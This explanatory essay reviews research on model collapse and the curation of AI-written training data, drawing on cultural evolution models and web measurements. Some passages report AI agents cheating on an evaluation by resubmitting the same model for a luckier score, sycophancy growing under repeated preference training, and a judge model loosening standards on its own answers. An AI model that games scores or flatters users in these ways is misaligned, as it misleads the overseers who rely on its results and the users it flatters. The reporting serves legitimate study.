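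Imitation alone rarely made a trait stronger, and when it did, small changes could remove the effect. Superstitious optimism grew when the first model had learned it from 24 examples, but with 26 examples it fell almost to zero by the sixth cycle. The researchers took one run that had amplified this trait and repeated it ten times with different random choices, and the trait never grew again. Sycophancy grew in five of ten repeats, but in none when they also retrained the first model.

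Preference training behaved differently because each round started from the model the previous round produced. The method, direct preference optimisation, makes preferred answers more probable and rejected ones less probable, with a penalty of weight β for moving away from the model that starts the round. As with repeated curation, *t* rounds with the same preference have the same effect in theory as a single round with a penalty of weight β/*t*. The penalty limits how far the model moves in each round, but not how far it moves in total. If every round starts from the original model, the full penalty applies each time.

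The experiment had no real users. The researchers always treated the newest model's answer as preferred and the original model's as rejected, so the results show what a consistent preference would do, not whether people have one. People do seem to consistently prefer flattery, and Roe and colleagues name sycophancy as a trait likely to grow this way.

As a bias grew, the model's writing usually got worse. One model that had learned superstitious optimism by imitation ended up writing almost nothing but lucky emojis, which would probably drive users away. Preference training did less visible damage. Sentences became much shorter, but the answers still made sense, so a developer might not notice the growing bias.

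There is less research on social and political bias over generations. *Fairness Feedback Loops* (Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot, 2024) found that training on earlier models' output could make later models less fair and reduce the representation of minority groups, even when the original data was unbiased. Choosing representative training batches reduced the harm, so in this case curation improved a social outcome by a standard that people had specified. Roe and colleagues also cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues (2025) in which GPT-2, a small model from 2019, became more politically biased as it trained repeatedly on political articles it had written.

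These two results on bias seem to conflict with the results on traits, which mostly held steady or decayed under imitation. The experiments used different models, data and measures, so we can't tell which difference matters. Roe and colleagues scored each model on only 12 questions per trait. They also trained on small datasets, so their results may not carry over to pretraining, the initial training on very large collections of text.

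None of these experiments combines several generations, human curators and a measure of values that is independent of what the curators rewarded. Two multi-generation studies of preferences, by Ren and colleagues and by Falahati and colleagues, tracked response length, which is easy to measure but not really a value. The 30-round experiment on helpfulness and safety comes closer, but its curation relied on automated scores and its model had only 1.5 billion weights. We don't yet know whether ordinary users' choices make successive models more or less honest.

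### Where curation has improved behaviour

There is better evidence that curation can improve values within a single generation. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a short list of written principles, then trains on the revisions. Next, a model compares pairs of answers against the principles, and its choices serve as the reward for reinforcement learning. Human raters found the resulting models less harmful than models trained on human judgements of harm, at a similar level of helpfulness.

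The method can work because, much as with checkable tasks, a model that sometimes writes harmful answers may still recognise them when it reads them. When the model rewrites an answer, that is guided variation, and when it chooses between two, that is selection. But training also spreads the judge's mistakes. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, cite evidence that training a model to be consistent can reinforce misaligned tendencies it already has. The judge's standards may also loosen if it shares weights with the model in training, as happened when Command R7B graded its own answers.

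Developers can also act earlier, by changing the pretraining data. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini and colleagues filtered harmful web text, rewrote some of it in a safer context and added examples of refusals. Attempts to get harmful answers then succeeded about 8% of the time, compared with 39% without these changes. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice and colleagues added synthetic documents about AI systems that behave well. A model with 6.9 billion weights then chose misaligned actions in 9% of test cases instead of 45%. Later training weakened this effect but did not remove it.

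These gains are large, and the second suggests that web text about AI may influence how later models behave. But both experiments stopped after one generation, and in both the researchers decided in advance what counted as good behaviour. Neither shows that such documents would appear on the web without someone choosing to write them.

### Failures with a test

Chen and colleagues studied ten failures that have public tests, including sycophancy, deception, social bias and revealing private information. For each failure, five AI agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to retrain an open model with 2 to 7 billion weights. An agent proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour and sent it to a separate evaluator, which scored it on three to five tests. The evaluator disqualified any method that clearly made the model worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions.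 The agents worked for up to 48 hours and could see each other's results and build on the best ones.

This is also curation, but the variants are training methods instead of answers. It works for all ten failures. Models trained with the leading methods did better than the untrained models on tests the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. The gains also mostly persisted in open-ended conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. By contrast, methods the agents had tuned to a single test did not generalise, which suggests that several tests together capture more of what people mean by a trait such as honesty.

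The agents' methods seldom introduced behaviour from outside the model being trained. The rules forbade training on a stronger model's answers, and about three quarters of the methods used the trained model's own outputs. The models could apparently already produce the good behaviour, and the agents found ways to make it more common. Sharing results may have helped. In a single comparison on sycophancy, agents closed 23% of the gap to a perfect score when they could read one another's results and 17% when they couldn't.

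Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' result is the best of about 150 attempts. Starting the agents from a human idea made no difference to their results.

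Even here, selection sometimes rewarded cheating. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score, and one such attempt reached the top three on its leaderboard. Chen and colleagues reported none of the cheating attempts as methods.

In the experiment closest to a real training loop, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After training on about 2,400 examples, that version scored 65% on an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model after its full alignment training. But Sonnet 5 had optimised for the same kind of audit, and the audit covered only those ten failures, so the score doesn't measure the model's values as a whole.

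### Judgement without a test

Somebody had to decide that those ten failures mattered and how to measure them. Models seem much weaker at judgements of this kind. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), published the same month, tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Such proposals often concern risks from future systems, so there may be no way to check a judgement soon after making it.

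To find out what considered judgement was, the researchers first had a model write the proposals, then asked safety researchers to score them, discuss their disagreements in pairs and score them again. Among judgements made with strong confidence, agreement between the safety researchers rose from 53% before discussion to 68% afterwards. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, while others arose because someone had misread a proposal. The researchers kept only pairs of proposals with a clear difference in score, which left 92 pairs with an estimated human agreement of 77%.

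The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels on 60% of the pairs, and most models scored close to chance. With so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points, so the ranking of the models means little. But Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents, also scored near chance, so being good at other tasks doesn't seem to make a model good at this kind of judgement.

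The two studies test different abilities, so they don't contradict each other. Chen's agents could try each idea and keep whatever scored well, while a model taking the TASTE test has to choose without running anything. The division that matters for curation is therefore partly between values that can be tested and those that depend on human judgement. Not giving in to a user's false belief, for example, can be tested fairly well, but people still have to decide what to test and which risks matter.

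We can estimate how much a weaker judge would slow selection. Suppose a curator compares two random outputs at a time and picks the better one with probability *q* whenever they differ. If the better kind has a share *p*, its next share is

p′ = p + (2q − 1) · p(1 − p).

This is the formula for potters who prefer to copy the better pot, with *b* = 2*q* − 1. When *q* is 77%, the human rate, *b* is 0.54, and the better kind grows from half of the output to more than 90% in four rounds. When *q* is 60%, *b* is 0.20, and the same change takes 11 rounds.

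The calculation assumes that the experts' labels are correct, which is uncertain. A reader of *TASTE* on the web forum LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The calculation also assumes that the judge makes mistakes at random, but Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when models compared proposals written for the same question, they gave too much weight to how well each one answered it. If a curator had the same bias, further rounds would favour proposals that answered the question well, whether or not the research was worth doing.

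## What is being curated in practice, and by whom?

Experimenters usually give their curators one or two criteria and a clean set of outputs. Outside the laboratory, many people handle a text before a model trains on it, and most of them aren't thinking about training data. The loop's effect on later models depends on how much model-written text enters the record and on what those people and their software keep.

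### How much new text do models write?

In 2022 Europol, the European Union's police agency, estimated that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025). Measured shares are much lower and vary with what researchers count.

| Who counted | What they counted | Share with signs of AI writing |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | All English pages in a July 2026 crawl | 10% |
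| Pew Research Center | Pages in that crawl dated after ChatGPT's release | 35% |
| Imperial College London, Stanford and the Internet Archive | New websites, first half of 2025 | About 35% |
| Graphite, a search-marketing firm | New articles and list-style articles since early 2025 | About half |

The first two figures come from *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), which sampled 490,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers train on. The third, from *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026), includes text that people wrote with AI help. The fourth, reported in Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), covers only the kind of page that businesses publish to attract search traffic. Graphite found that the AI-written share had stopped growing at about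 half.

Even if the AI-written share of new pages stays level, the share among all pages will keep rising as new pages are added to old ones. A developer who trains on many years of crawls gets a much smaller share of AI text than the figures for new pages suggest, because the crawls also include older pages. Such training is closer to accumulating data than to replacing old data with new.

Detectors make two kinds of mistake, which partly cancel. If AI wrote a fraction π of the pages, and a detector flags a fraction *h* of those and a fraction *f* of the rest, the flagged share is

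s = πh + (1 − π)f.

The detector that Bestvater and colleagues used flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT existed, so its false positive rate, *f*, is about 1%. If it catches every AI page, the true share behind the 10% figure is 9.1%. If it misses a tenth of them, the true share is 10.1%, and if it misses three tenths, 13%. Errors of this size don't change the overall picture, but they matter where AI text is rare. In 2026 the detector flagged more than 9% of .com pages but only around 1% of .edu and .gov pages, and the lower figure is too close to the false positive rate to tell us much.

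The detector's verdicts on individual pages are less reliable than its totals. According to the Pew Research Center's methodology, a second detector agreed with the first on 96% of pages, but most pages are easy cases that both classify as human-written. If the two flag equally many pages, the published agreement statistics imply that each confirms only about 63% of the pages the other flags. The 35% figure is also weaker because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, and these aren't a random sample of the web.

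Dolezal and colleagues reached the same 35% with different data, but their detector came from the same company, Pangram, so the agreement is not fully independent. They tested it on only 20 human and 20 AI texts of each length. A detector that wrongly flags 10% of human texts would still have about a 12% chance of making no mistakes on 20 of them. The detector also found almost no AI text on websites from before ChatGPT, which is better evidence for its accuracy.

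AI-written sites were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other sites, and their average score for positive tone was about twice as high. In months with more AI text, the researchers found no significant rise in false statements or in uniformity of style, though they could easily miss a small effect with only 33 monthly samples. The cheerful tone might come from training on human approval, but it might also reflect who uses AI, since some publishers, such as companies selling products, have more reason to sound cheerful than others.

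Some habits of style seem to have spread by hitchhiking, meaning that they came along with text people chose for other reasons. Bestvater and colleagues found that em dashes were about twice as frequent on recent pages in early 2026 as three years earlier. Presumably few people chose an AI draft for its em dashes. Typical AI words such as "delve" more than doubled in frequency by early 2024 and then levelled off, while em dashes began to climb only in 2025. The timing may differ because later models had different habits.

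### Synthetic data that developers add on purpose

Developers also generate training data themselves, and some publish the amounts. Microsoft's technical report on phi-4 (2024) lists a pretraining mixture with 40% synthetic data and another 15% rewritten web pages. NVIDIA reported that more than 98% of the data it used to align Nemotron-4 340B (2024) was synthetic. Post-training, in which a pretrained model learns to follow instructions and solve problems, therefore depends much less on crawled web data. For this reason, Dolezal and colleagues expect AI text on the web to affect mainly pretraining.

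Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models to test different data mixtures. To make the synthetic text, a model either rephrased existing web pages or wrote new passages in the style of a textbook.

| Training data | Result compared with web text alone |
|---|---|
| Rephrased pages only | No faster learning |
| One third rephrased pages, two thirds web text | Same loss reached 5 to 10 times faster with large data budgets |
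| Textbook-style text only | Notably higher loss on many subjects, especially with small data budgets |

The best share of rephrased text settled at around 30%. Generators with more than about 8 billion weights didn't necessarily produce better training data. Training on rephrased pages showed no sign of collapse at the scales the researchers expect developers to reach, while mixtures with textbook-style text showed some of the patterns that collapse theories predict. This is probably because a rephrased page keeps its human author's facts, whereas a textbook-style passage contains only what the generator had already learned. The study covers one round of training, so it doesn't show whether the benefit would survive if the next generator were trained on these models' output.

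### The filters a document meets

A web page has to pass several filters before it reaches a training set, and each rewards something different.

| Filter | Who runs it | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Author | The person or business that posts the text | Text that serves the author's purpose, such as answering a question or selling a product |
| Platform | Moderators and automated rules | Text that breaks no rules |
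| Ranking | Search engines and social feeds | Links, clicks and predicted interest |
| Crawler | Archives such as Common Crawl, and developers | Pages that are public and easy to reach |
| Deduplication | Dataset engineers | Wording that differs from other pages |
| Quality classifier | Dataset engineers, often using a model's grades | Resemblance to pages that a person or model rated highly |

None of these filters reliably checks whether a page is true. A careful author may check, and a classifier may favour pages that look like encyclopedia entries, but a false page can look like one too. The crawler also underrepresents sites that require payment or a login, including many news archives.

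*The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes the later steps in unusual detail for FineWeb, an open dataset of 15 trillion tokens. The team started from 96 Common Crawl snapshots, extracted the text, kept the English pages, and removed pages with signs of poor quality, such as too many repeated lines. They then removed near-duplicates within each snapshot.

Removing duplicates across all snapshots at once worked badly. In one of the oldest snapshots, it discarded about 90% of the text, and a model trained on the remaining 10% did worse than one trained on the discarded text. The remaining text contained more advertisements and lists of keywords. Good pages often stay online for years and appear in many crawls, so a filter that removes repeated text can select against quality.

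To make FineWeb-Edu, a smaller version of FineWeb, the researchers had Llama-3-70B grade about 460,000 pages for educational value, then trained a small classifier to imitate the grades. The classifier kept 1.3 trillion tokens. A model trained on these scored 37% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 33% for one trained on ordinary FineWeb. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the score rose from 46% to 57%. A language model's grades thus determined which pages were used to train later models. The grading model was separate from the models being trained, but if several developers used the same one, their datasets would all reflect its grading preferences.

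Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, estimated how much such work has contributed. They trained small models using combinations of public datasets and model designs from each year between 2019 and 2025, then compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better model designs by a factor of 3.7. The 2019 dataset contained pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 dataset drew on the whole web and used a classifier trained to predict which pages would improve a model.

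The factor of 12.0 reflects more than selection, because the newer datasets are also larger and their text was extracted from pages more cleanly. Patel and Han also doubt that strict filtering helps large models as much as small ones. A strict filter leaves so little text that a large model has to be trained on it dozens of times, which can be worse than training on more text of lower average quality. They did not test how synthetic data affects this tradeoff.

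### Curation under load

AI makes content so easy to produce that it strains filters people designed for smaller volumes. In *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026), the music streaming service Deezer said it was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks made up only 1% to 3% of streams, and up to 85% of their streams in 2025 were fraudulent, typically from automated accounts that play tracks to collect royalties.

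This looks like very strong selection, but it doesn't show that listeners reject AI music. Deezer labels the tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations, so most listeners never get the chance to choose one. Stream counts also cover the whole catalogue, including decades of older songs, while upload counts cover only new ones. AI tracks could make up half of a later music model's training set if its developer sampled evenly from new uploads, but they would almost disappear if the developer weighted tracks by streams.

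The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, instead limited each submitter to two papers a month from 1 October 2026. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". ArXiv's *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* describes the limit as a stopgap. *Times Higher Education* reported in November that October's submissions still reached a record 42,152.

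That is a rise of 4.4% in a month, compared with about 3% a month if submissions double steadily over two years. We don't know how many papers would have arrived without the cap, but it did not stop the growth. Such a cap affects only the most prolific submitters, and it limits their good and bad papers alike. Selecting for quality takes moderators' time, which the server was short of.

### What happens if publication rewards only what is common?

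So far, we have treated variants as separate items, such as a word or an answer. Text also has structure that spans many words, as when a clue on page 3 of a detective story explains the arrest on page 300. In *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, Riis (2026) worked out how publication affects such structure.

Riis imagines a public record that writers both learn from and add to. Each writer is an *n*-gram model, which counts how often each token follows the previous *n* − 1 tokens and draws its next token from those counts. Without any filter, drift removes rare forms. After a trigram writer (*n* = 3) completely rewrote Conan Doyle's fiction 12 times, 47% of the distinct words survived, but only 21% of the distinct three-word sequences. When each round replaced only a quarter of the text, 86% of the words and 72% of the sequences survived.

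A text that repeats the pattern 001001001 illustrates longer structure. An *n*-gram writer with *n* = 2, which predicts each token from the one before it, learns that 1 is always followed by 0, and that 0 is followed equally often by 0 and 1. Its own text therefore contains the blocks 000 and 101, each about one time in six, though neither occurs in the original. Riis calls a text *n*-shallow if an *n*-gram writer could have produced all its statistics. The KL divergence measures any deeper structure. Here it is the average number of extra bits needed to encode a block using the *n*-gram writer's predictions, which is two thirds of a bit for this pattern and blocks of three.

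Riis then compares two ways of publishing. Under descriptive publication, writers add text that mirrors the record, by repeating passages in proportion to how common they are or writing from their counts. They may plan before publishing, but no standard favours one plan over another. Riis proves that the record can then settle only in a shallow state. Writers with short memories keep replacing long patterns with approximations, and nobody restores the originals.

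Under normative publication, text has to meet a standard, such as a proof being valid or an idea being new. Let p(a|c) be the probability that a writer puts token *a* after context *c*, and w(a|c) the probability that the continuation starting with *a* will be accepted. The published frequencies are

q(a|c) = p(a|c) · w(a|c) / V(c),

where V(c) is the average acceptance rate after that context. This is again the replicator equation, with acceptance as fitness. In our example, suppose a publisher rejects any text containing 000 or 101. The only long texts that survive repeat the original pattern, although the writer can't remember it. The next short-memory writer will make the same mistakes, so the publisher has to keep rejecting them in every generation.

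Riis proved that if the standard demands structure that short-memory writers can't produce, the record settles with some of that structure intact. The divergence is then above zero and at most

L · log₂ s bits,

where *s* is the number of different tokens and *L* is the number of tokens by which each block exceeds *n*. The limit corresponds to a text in which the longer context fully determines each of those extra tokens, while a short-memory writer can only guess among all *s* possibilities.

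The worked run uses a vocabulary of five tokens, trigram writers and blocks of five tokens, so *L* is 2 and the limit is about 4.64 bits. In each of 40 generations, trigram writers supplied 20% of the text and writers that handle whole blocks supplied 80%. The divergence ended below 0.00001 bits when the block writers repeated the existing record, but settled at 2.57 bits, 55% of the limit, when they followed a standard.

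The run is weaker evidence than the contrast suggests. Its starting text came from a trigram model, so the descriptive version had little deep structure to lose. In the normative version, the standard was a fixed, randomly chosen distribution of blocks, and the block writers drew text directly from it instead of choosing among the trigram writers' drafts. In dual-inheritance terms, this is migration from an outside source, so although the equation for q(a|c) describes selection, the 2.57 bits don't measure what selection alone would preserve.

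The theorem also applies only to standards that demand deep structure. A platform that rewards a pleasant tone in every sentence does not set such a standard, because a writer with a short memory could meet it. In Riis's example with the Conan Doyle text, a filter favoured words that let the writer continue without running out of known three-word sequences. The writer kept going for longer, but the text became more repetitive.

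Later models inherit these effects by training on the published record. Riis proved that a learner trained to predict the record's next token recovers the record's token frequencies, if the learner is flexible enough to represent them. The record contains only accepted text. Leaving out rejected drafts helps a model that has to produce finished proofs, but may hurt one that has to learn debugging or proof search, where failed attempts are informative.

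Riis does not claim that modern language models behave like *n*-gram writers. An *n*-gram model treats "the cat slept" and "the kitten slept" as unrelated, whereas a neural network generalises from one to the other and can write sequences it has never seen. Modern models can also process more than 100,000 tokens at once, so text that is shallow by that standard could still contain the whole plot of a detective story. The theory is more relevant if models use much less of their context than they can process, or if the structure extends beyond that context, as in a scientific debate that runs through hundreds of papers.

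### Have frontier models begun to collapse?

If AI text on the web were causing the kind of collapse seen in the first experiments, new models should be getting worse at predicting real text. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the pretraining loss of the company's models, which allows a partial check. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so lower is again better.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5 for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. All were tested on the same unseen data from OpenAI's own codebase. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If loss was calculated with natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell by 2% a year and then by 14% a year. In the OPT-125m experiment, nine generations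 of uncurated training raised loss by roughly 0.5.

Kaplan (2026) reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic's loss has been falling too. Kaplan notes that this measure doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later. The improvement therefore can't come from post-training hiding damage from pretraining, when most web text enters a model.

The forecast of a general and rapid collapse has therefore failed for these developers. AI text may still have done harm, because we can't see how fast loss would have fallen without it. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then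 applied the accumulated research all at once. That is a simpler explanation than the spread of AI text across the web in those years. The shape of the curve is also uncertain, because the test set is small and OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

Penedo and colleagues made a more direct comparison by training small models on individual Common Crawl snapshots. Stock chatbot phrases became much more common in snapshots taken after ChatGPT's release, but models trained on those snapshots showed no sign of serious harm. The study dates from 2024, when the AI-written share was less than half of what it is now.

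Neither test can rule out the loss of rare content. OpenAI's test data is code, which programmers and automatic tests check more thoroughly than most writing. A model could lose the ability to write in a regional dialect or describe an obscure disease without getting worse at predicting code. If earlier models wrote some of the code in the test set, later models might also predict it better for that reason alone.

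Even a test on general text would barely show such a decline, because the average depends mostly on common material. If a subject accounts for one token in 100,000 and a model becomes so bad at it that its loss there rises by 5, the average loss rises by only 0.00005. That is about 1/3,000 of the improvement OpenAI now makes in a year.

A loss test also measures how well a model predicts text it is given, while later models learn from what it writes unprompted. A model can do better at one than the other. For example, the celebrity-face generator could copy glasses from a photograph but rarely drew them on its own.

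## Does curation play the part that selection plays in dual-inheritance models?

Selection is only one of the forces in dual-inheritance theory, and some of the others can also improve a population's culture or keep it from decaying. Curation plays the part of selection only if it does something in the training loop that migration and learner bias don't. So we need to compare the forces one at a time, then look at what cultural theorists found when they removed selection.

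### How closely the forces match

Adding fresh real data to training is almost exactly like migration. The same equations describe both, and neither favours one variant over another. But the real data has to come from a separate population. If people write with AI help, their posts already contain some of the models' patterns, so adding those posts restores less of what the models have lost.

Picking one of several answers corresponds to biased transmission, because it changes how common the answers are without altering any of them. The bias is a content bias when a programmer posts the fix that works, and a conformist bias when a developer trains on a model's most common answer.

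Learner bias is harder to classify. It resembles guided variation in that learners change what they receive, and can do so without variants to choose from. But the potter made a thicker base after seeing thin ones crack, whereas a model that starts writing "wringed" for "wrung" hasn't tested whether the new form works better. The potter's closest counterpart in the loop is a user who runs the code and corrects it. The model's change is closer to what Sperber calls attraction, in which learners rebuild a form toward one that comes easily to them. People do this too. *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* describes experiments in which adults learned a small artificial language from one another's output. Each adult had only a weak bias against unpredictable variation, but the variation disappeared over the chain.

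A laboratory that sets a criterion in advance resembles a breeder. Breeders predict the next generation's gain by multiplying the gap between the selected parents and the average by heritability, the fraction of that gap that offspring inherit. In the eigenvalue experiment, the first network was right about 20% of the time and the verifier kept only correct answers, so the gap was 80 percentage points. The next network was right nearly 40% of the time, so it inherited about a quarter of the gap, whereas the replicator equation assumes that all of the gap is inherited.

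In dual-inheritance models, natural selection acts on whoever carries a variant. In the loop, the carriers are models and the people who use them. Suppose a model gains users because it writes good code, and its share of all AI-written text rises from 30% to 50%. All its habits then become more common in the record, including ones that no reader likes. The users' choice of model is biased transmission, but its effect on the habits the model carries is natural selection.

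People can also be the carriers. In *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) simulated people who use AI either to complement their own work or to substitute for it. They asked when widespread AI use could lead to "cultural collapse", in which people produce less variation and cumulative culture slows down, and proposed selection between groups as a safeguard.

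### Why copying alone does not improve a population

Rogers (1988), in *Does biology constrain culture*, presented a model in which some people learn alone and others copy, which takes less effort. As the tutorial *Model 18* explains, the two types end up coexisting, and the population is then no better off than if everyone learned alone. Biologists call this Rogers' paradox, because it seems obvious that a population would gain from copying.

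Suppose the right behaviour is worth 10 points and learning it alone takes away 4, so people who learn alone score 6. Copying takes away nothing, but in one generation in ten the world changes and all the old behaviour becomes wrong. The first copier, surrounded by people who learn alone, is right 90% of the time and scores 9 on average. Copying therefore spreads, but as it does, copiers increasingly copy one another and pass on outdated behaviour. By the time only a sixth of the population learns alone, copiers are right 60% of the time and score 6 on average, the same as people who learn alone.

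Programming advice can become outdated in the same way. When a software library changes, somebody has to run code on the new version before there is any useful advice about it to copy. Models that learn only from one another's answers will keep repeating the old advice.

Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007), in *Critical social learning*, proposed a solution. Learners copy first, and work the problem out for themselves only if the copied behaviour proves unsatisfactory. In our example, if everyone does this and testing is free and reliable, the copied behaviour works nine times out of ten and earns 10. Otherwise the learner works alone and earns 6, so the average is 9.6. Enquist and colleagues found that this strategy always does better than pure copying and usually does better than learning alone. Other strategies can displace it only if transmission is very unfaithful, the environment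 changes a lot, or copying costs much more than learning alone.

Testing matters even more when culture consists of many traits. In *Evolution of imitation does not explain the origin of human cumulative culture*, Enquist and Ghirlanda (2007) tracked the value of many traits at once and found that genetic evolution favours only limited copying, because harmful traits accumulate along with useful ones. More refined copying can evolve if people can identify and discard the harmful traits, which Enquist and Ghirlanda call adaptive filtering.

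To see why, suppose each generation adds one useful trait and two harmful ones, then passes on a fixed share of all its traits. The numbers of useful and harmful traits level off as follows.

| Share passed on | Useful traits | Harmful traits, no filter | Harmful traits, if learners discard half each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 20 | 3.6 |
| 99% | 100 | 200 | 4.0 |

Better copying multiplies the harm as much as the benefit unless there is a filter, in which case nearly all the additional traits are useful. Curation is likewise more valuable for language models that learn better, because a model that learns its training text more accurately also learns the mistakes in it more accurately.

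### Henrich's ratchet

Even useful skills can decay if each learner falls a little short of the teacher. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) uses this to explain why Tasmanians lost technology after rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians 200 km to the north had almost all of these and hundreds more. Tasmanians had once made bone tools, but these disappear from the archaeological record about 3,500 years ago.

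In Henrich's model, each of *N* people tries to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. Most do worse than this expert, but a few do better through luck or experiment. The likeliest result is *a* units below the expert, and *b* measures how widely the results spread. The average skill of the group then changes in each generation by

−a + b(0.577 + ln N).

Henrich draws the results of copying from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. Because of the tail, the average copy is 0.577*b* better than the most likely one, so learners end up *a* − 0.577*b* below the expert on average. The expert was the best of *N* people, and the best of *N* draws from this distribution exceeds the average by *b* ln *N*. Subtracting the learners' average loss from the expert's lead gives the formula. *Model 9*, another tutorial, derives the same result and confirms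 by simulation that small groups lose skill while large ones gain it.

Setting the change to zero gives the size at which a group just maintains its skill:

N* = e^(a/b − 0.577).

With *a* = 7 and *b* = 2, this is 18.6, so a group needs at least 19 learners.

| Learners | Change in average skill per generation |
|---|---|
| 1 | −5.8 |
| 4 | −3.1 |
| 18 | −0.06 |
| 19 | +0.04 |
| 100 | +3.4 |
| 1,000 | +8.0 |

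Harder skills need far more people to maintain them. If *a* is 14 instead of 7, the threshold rises from 19 people to 616. This could explain why Tasmanians lost their bone tools while their stone tools slightly improved.

A developer who generates *N* answers, keeps the best one and trains the next model on such picks is in a similar position. Here *a* is how far the next model's most likely answer falls short of the answers it learned from, and *b* is how much its answers vary. With the same values as before, keeping the best of four would lower quality by 3.1 units per round, while keeping the best of 50 would raise it by 2.0. A curator who picks at random gets the result in the first row, whatever *N* is.

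Under the replicator equation, progress stops once variety runs out. The learners in Henrich's model, however, make new mistakes in every generation, and a few are improvements, so progress can continue indefinitely. More varied mistakes (a larger *b*) speed it up.

The Gumbel distribution's long upper tail may overstate the benefit of choosing from more candidates. Going from 10 candidates to 1,000 raises the expected best from 1.8 to 5.4 standard deviations above the average under a Gumbel distribution, but only from 1.5 to 3.2 under an ordinary bell curve. How much a developer gains from generating more answers therefore depends on how often the model produces exceptionally good ones.

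In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Vaesen, Collard and colleagues object that the result depends on everyone copying the best person. In simulations, population size did not affect skill when learners copied the most common behaviour or their own parents. When they copied at random, it mattered only within a certain range. Studies of small-scale societies suggest that people learn mainly from their parents, at least at first.

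Henrich found the same threshold when people copied their parents part of the time. But that formula holds only if children lose nothing when they copy their parents. If they lose as much as other learners do, and half of all learners copy a parent instead of the expert, the threshold in our example rises from 19 to 346.

Vaesen and colleagues also object that the model defines a complex skill as one that is hard to copy, which is only one of several possible definitions. They add that people who lose their best teachers can practise more, and that the archaeological and ethnographic evidence conflicts with the predicted link between population size and complexity.

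These are serious problems for an explanation of Tasmania, but most of them matter less for a training loop. A developer with a good verifier can keep the best of a thousand answers, whereas we don't know whether ancient toolmakers copied the best person in a group that large. The result about conformity does apply to training. If a developer keeps the answer a model gives most often, generating more answers won't improve the choice once that answer is known.

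*Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* reports evidence that people can preserve a discovery by copying selectively. Participants earned points by moving through networks in which the best strategy was to accept losses early. Only one of the 600 people in all-human populations discovered this strategy. In 15 other populations, the first generation of eight players included three machines that had learned the strategy by practising on 1,000 networks.

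Each later participant saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from, without knowing which were machines. In the generation after the machines, 90% of participants chose a machine. The strategy then survived in all four human generations in 9 of the 15 populations. In a simulation of the same process, adding machines no longer helped the population adopt the strategy if learners chose whom to copy at random. The machines supplied the variation, but the strategy lasted because people could see who scored well.

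### The same test with language models

In iterated learning, a language that learners never need to use for communication becomes easier to learn but can degenerate, for example by using one word for many meanings. When learners also have to make themselves understood, the language develops systematic structure.

In a one-page letter to *Nature*, *Cultural evolution can help to interpret AI model collapse*, Smith, Kirby and colleagues (2024) connected this kind of research with model collapse. Guo, Wu and Yiu, in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, summarise the letter as arguing that models that train on their own output face pressure to be learnable but no matching pressure to be expressive. They mistakenly credit this argument to Shumailov and colleagues.

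Guo, Wu and Yiu then tested the idea. They started with 50,000 passages from the Pile, a large text collection, and fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B for ten generations, each time on passages that the previous model had written. Every generation started from the same base model, so changes could pass down only through the text. They ran each version of the experiment five times with different random seeds.

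One version kept all the text, another kept a random 70%, and the third kept the 70% that the larger LLaMA-2-13B scored highest on three tasks. The tasks tested whether a reader could answer questions from a passage, whether its statements were consistent, and whether a summary preserved its meaning.

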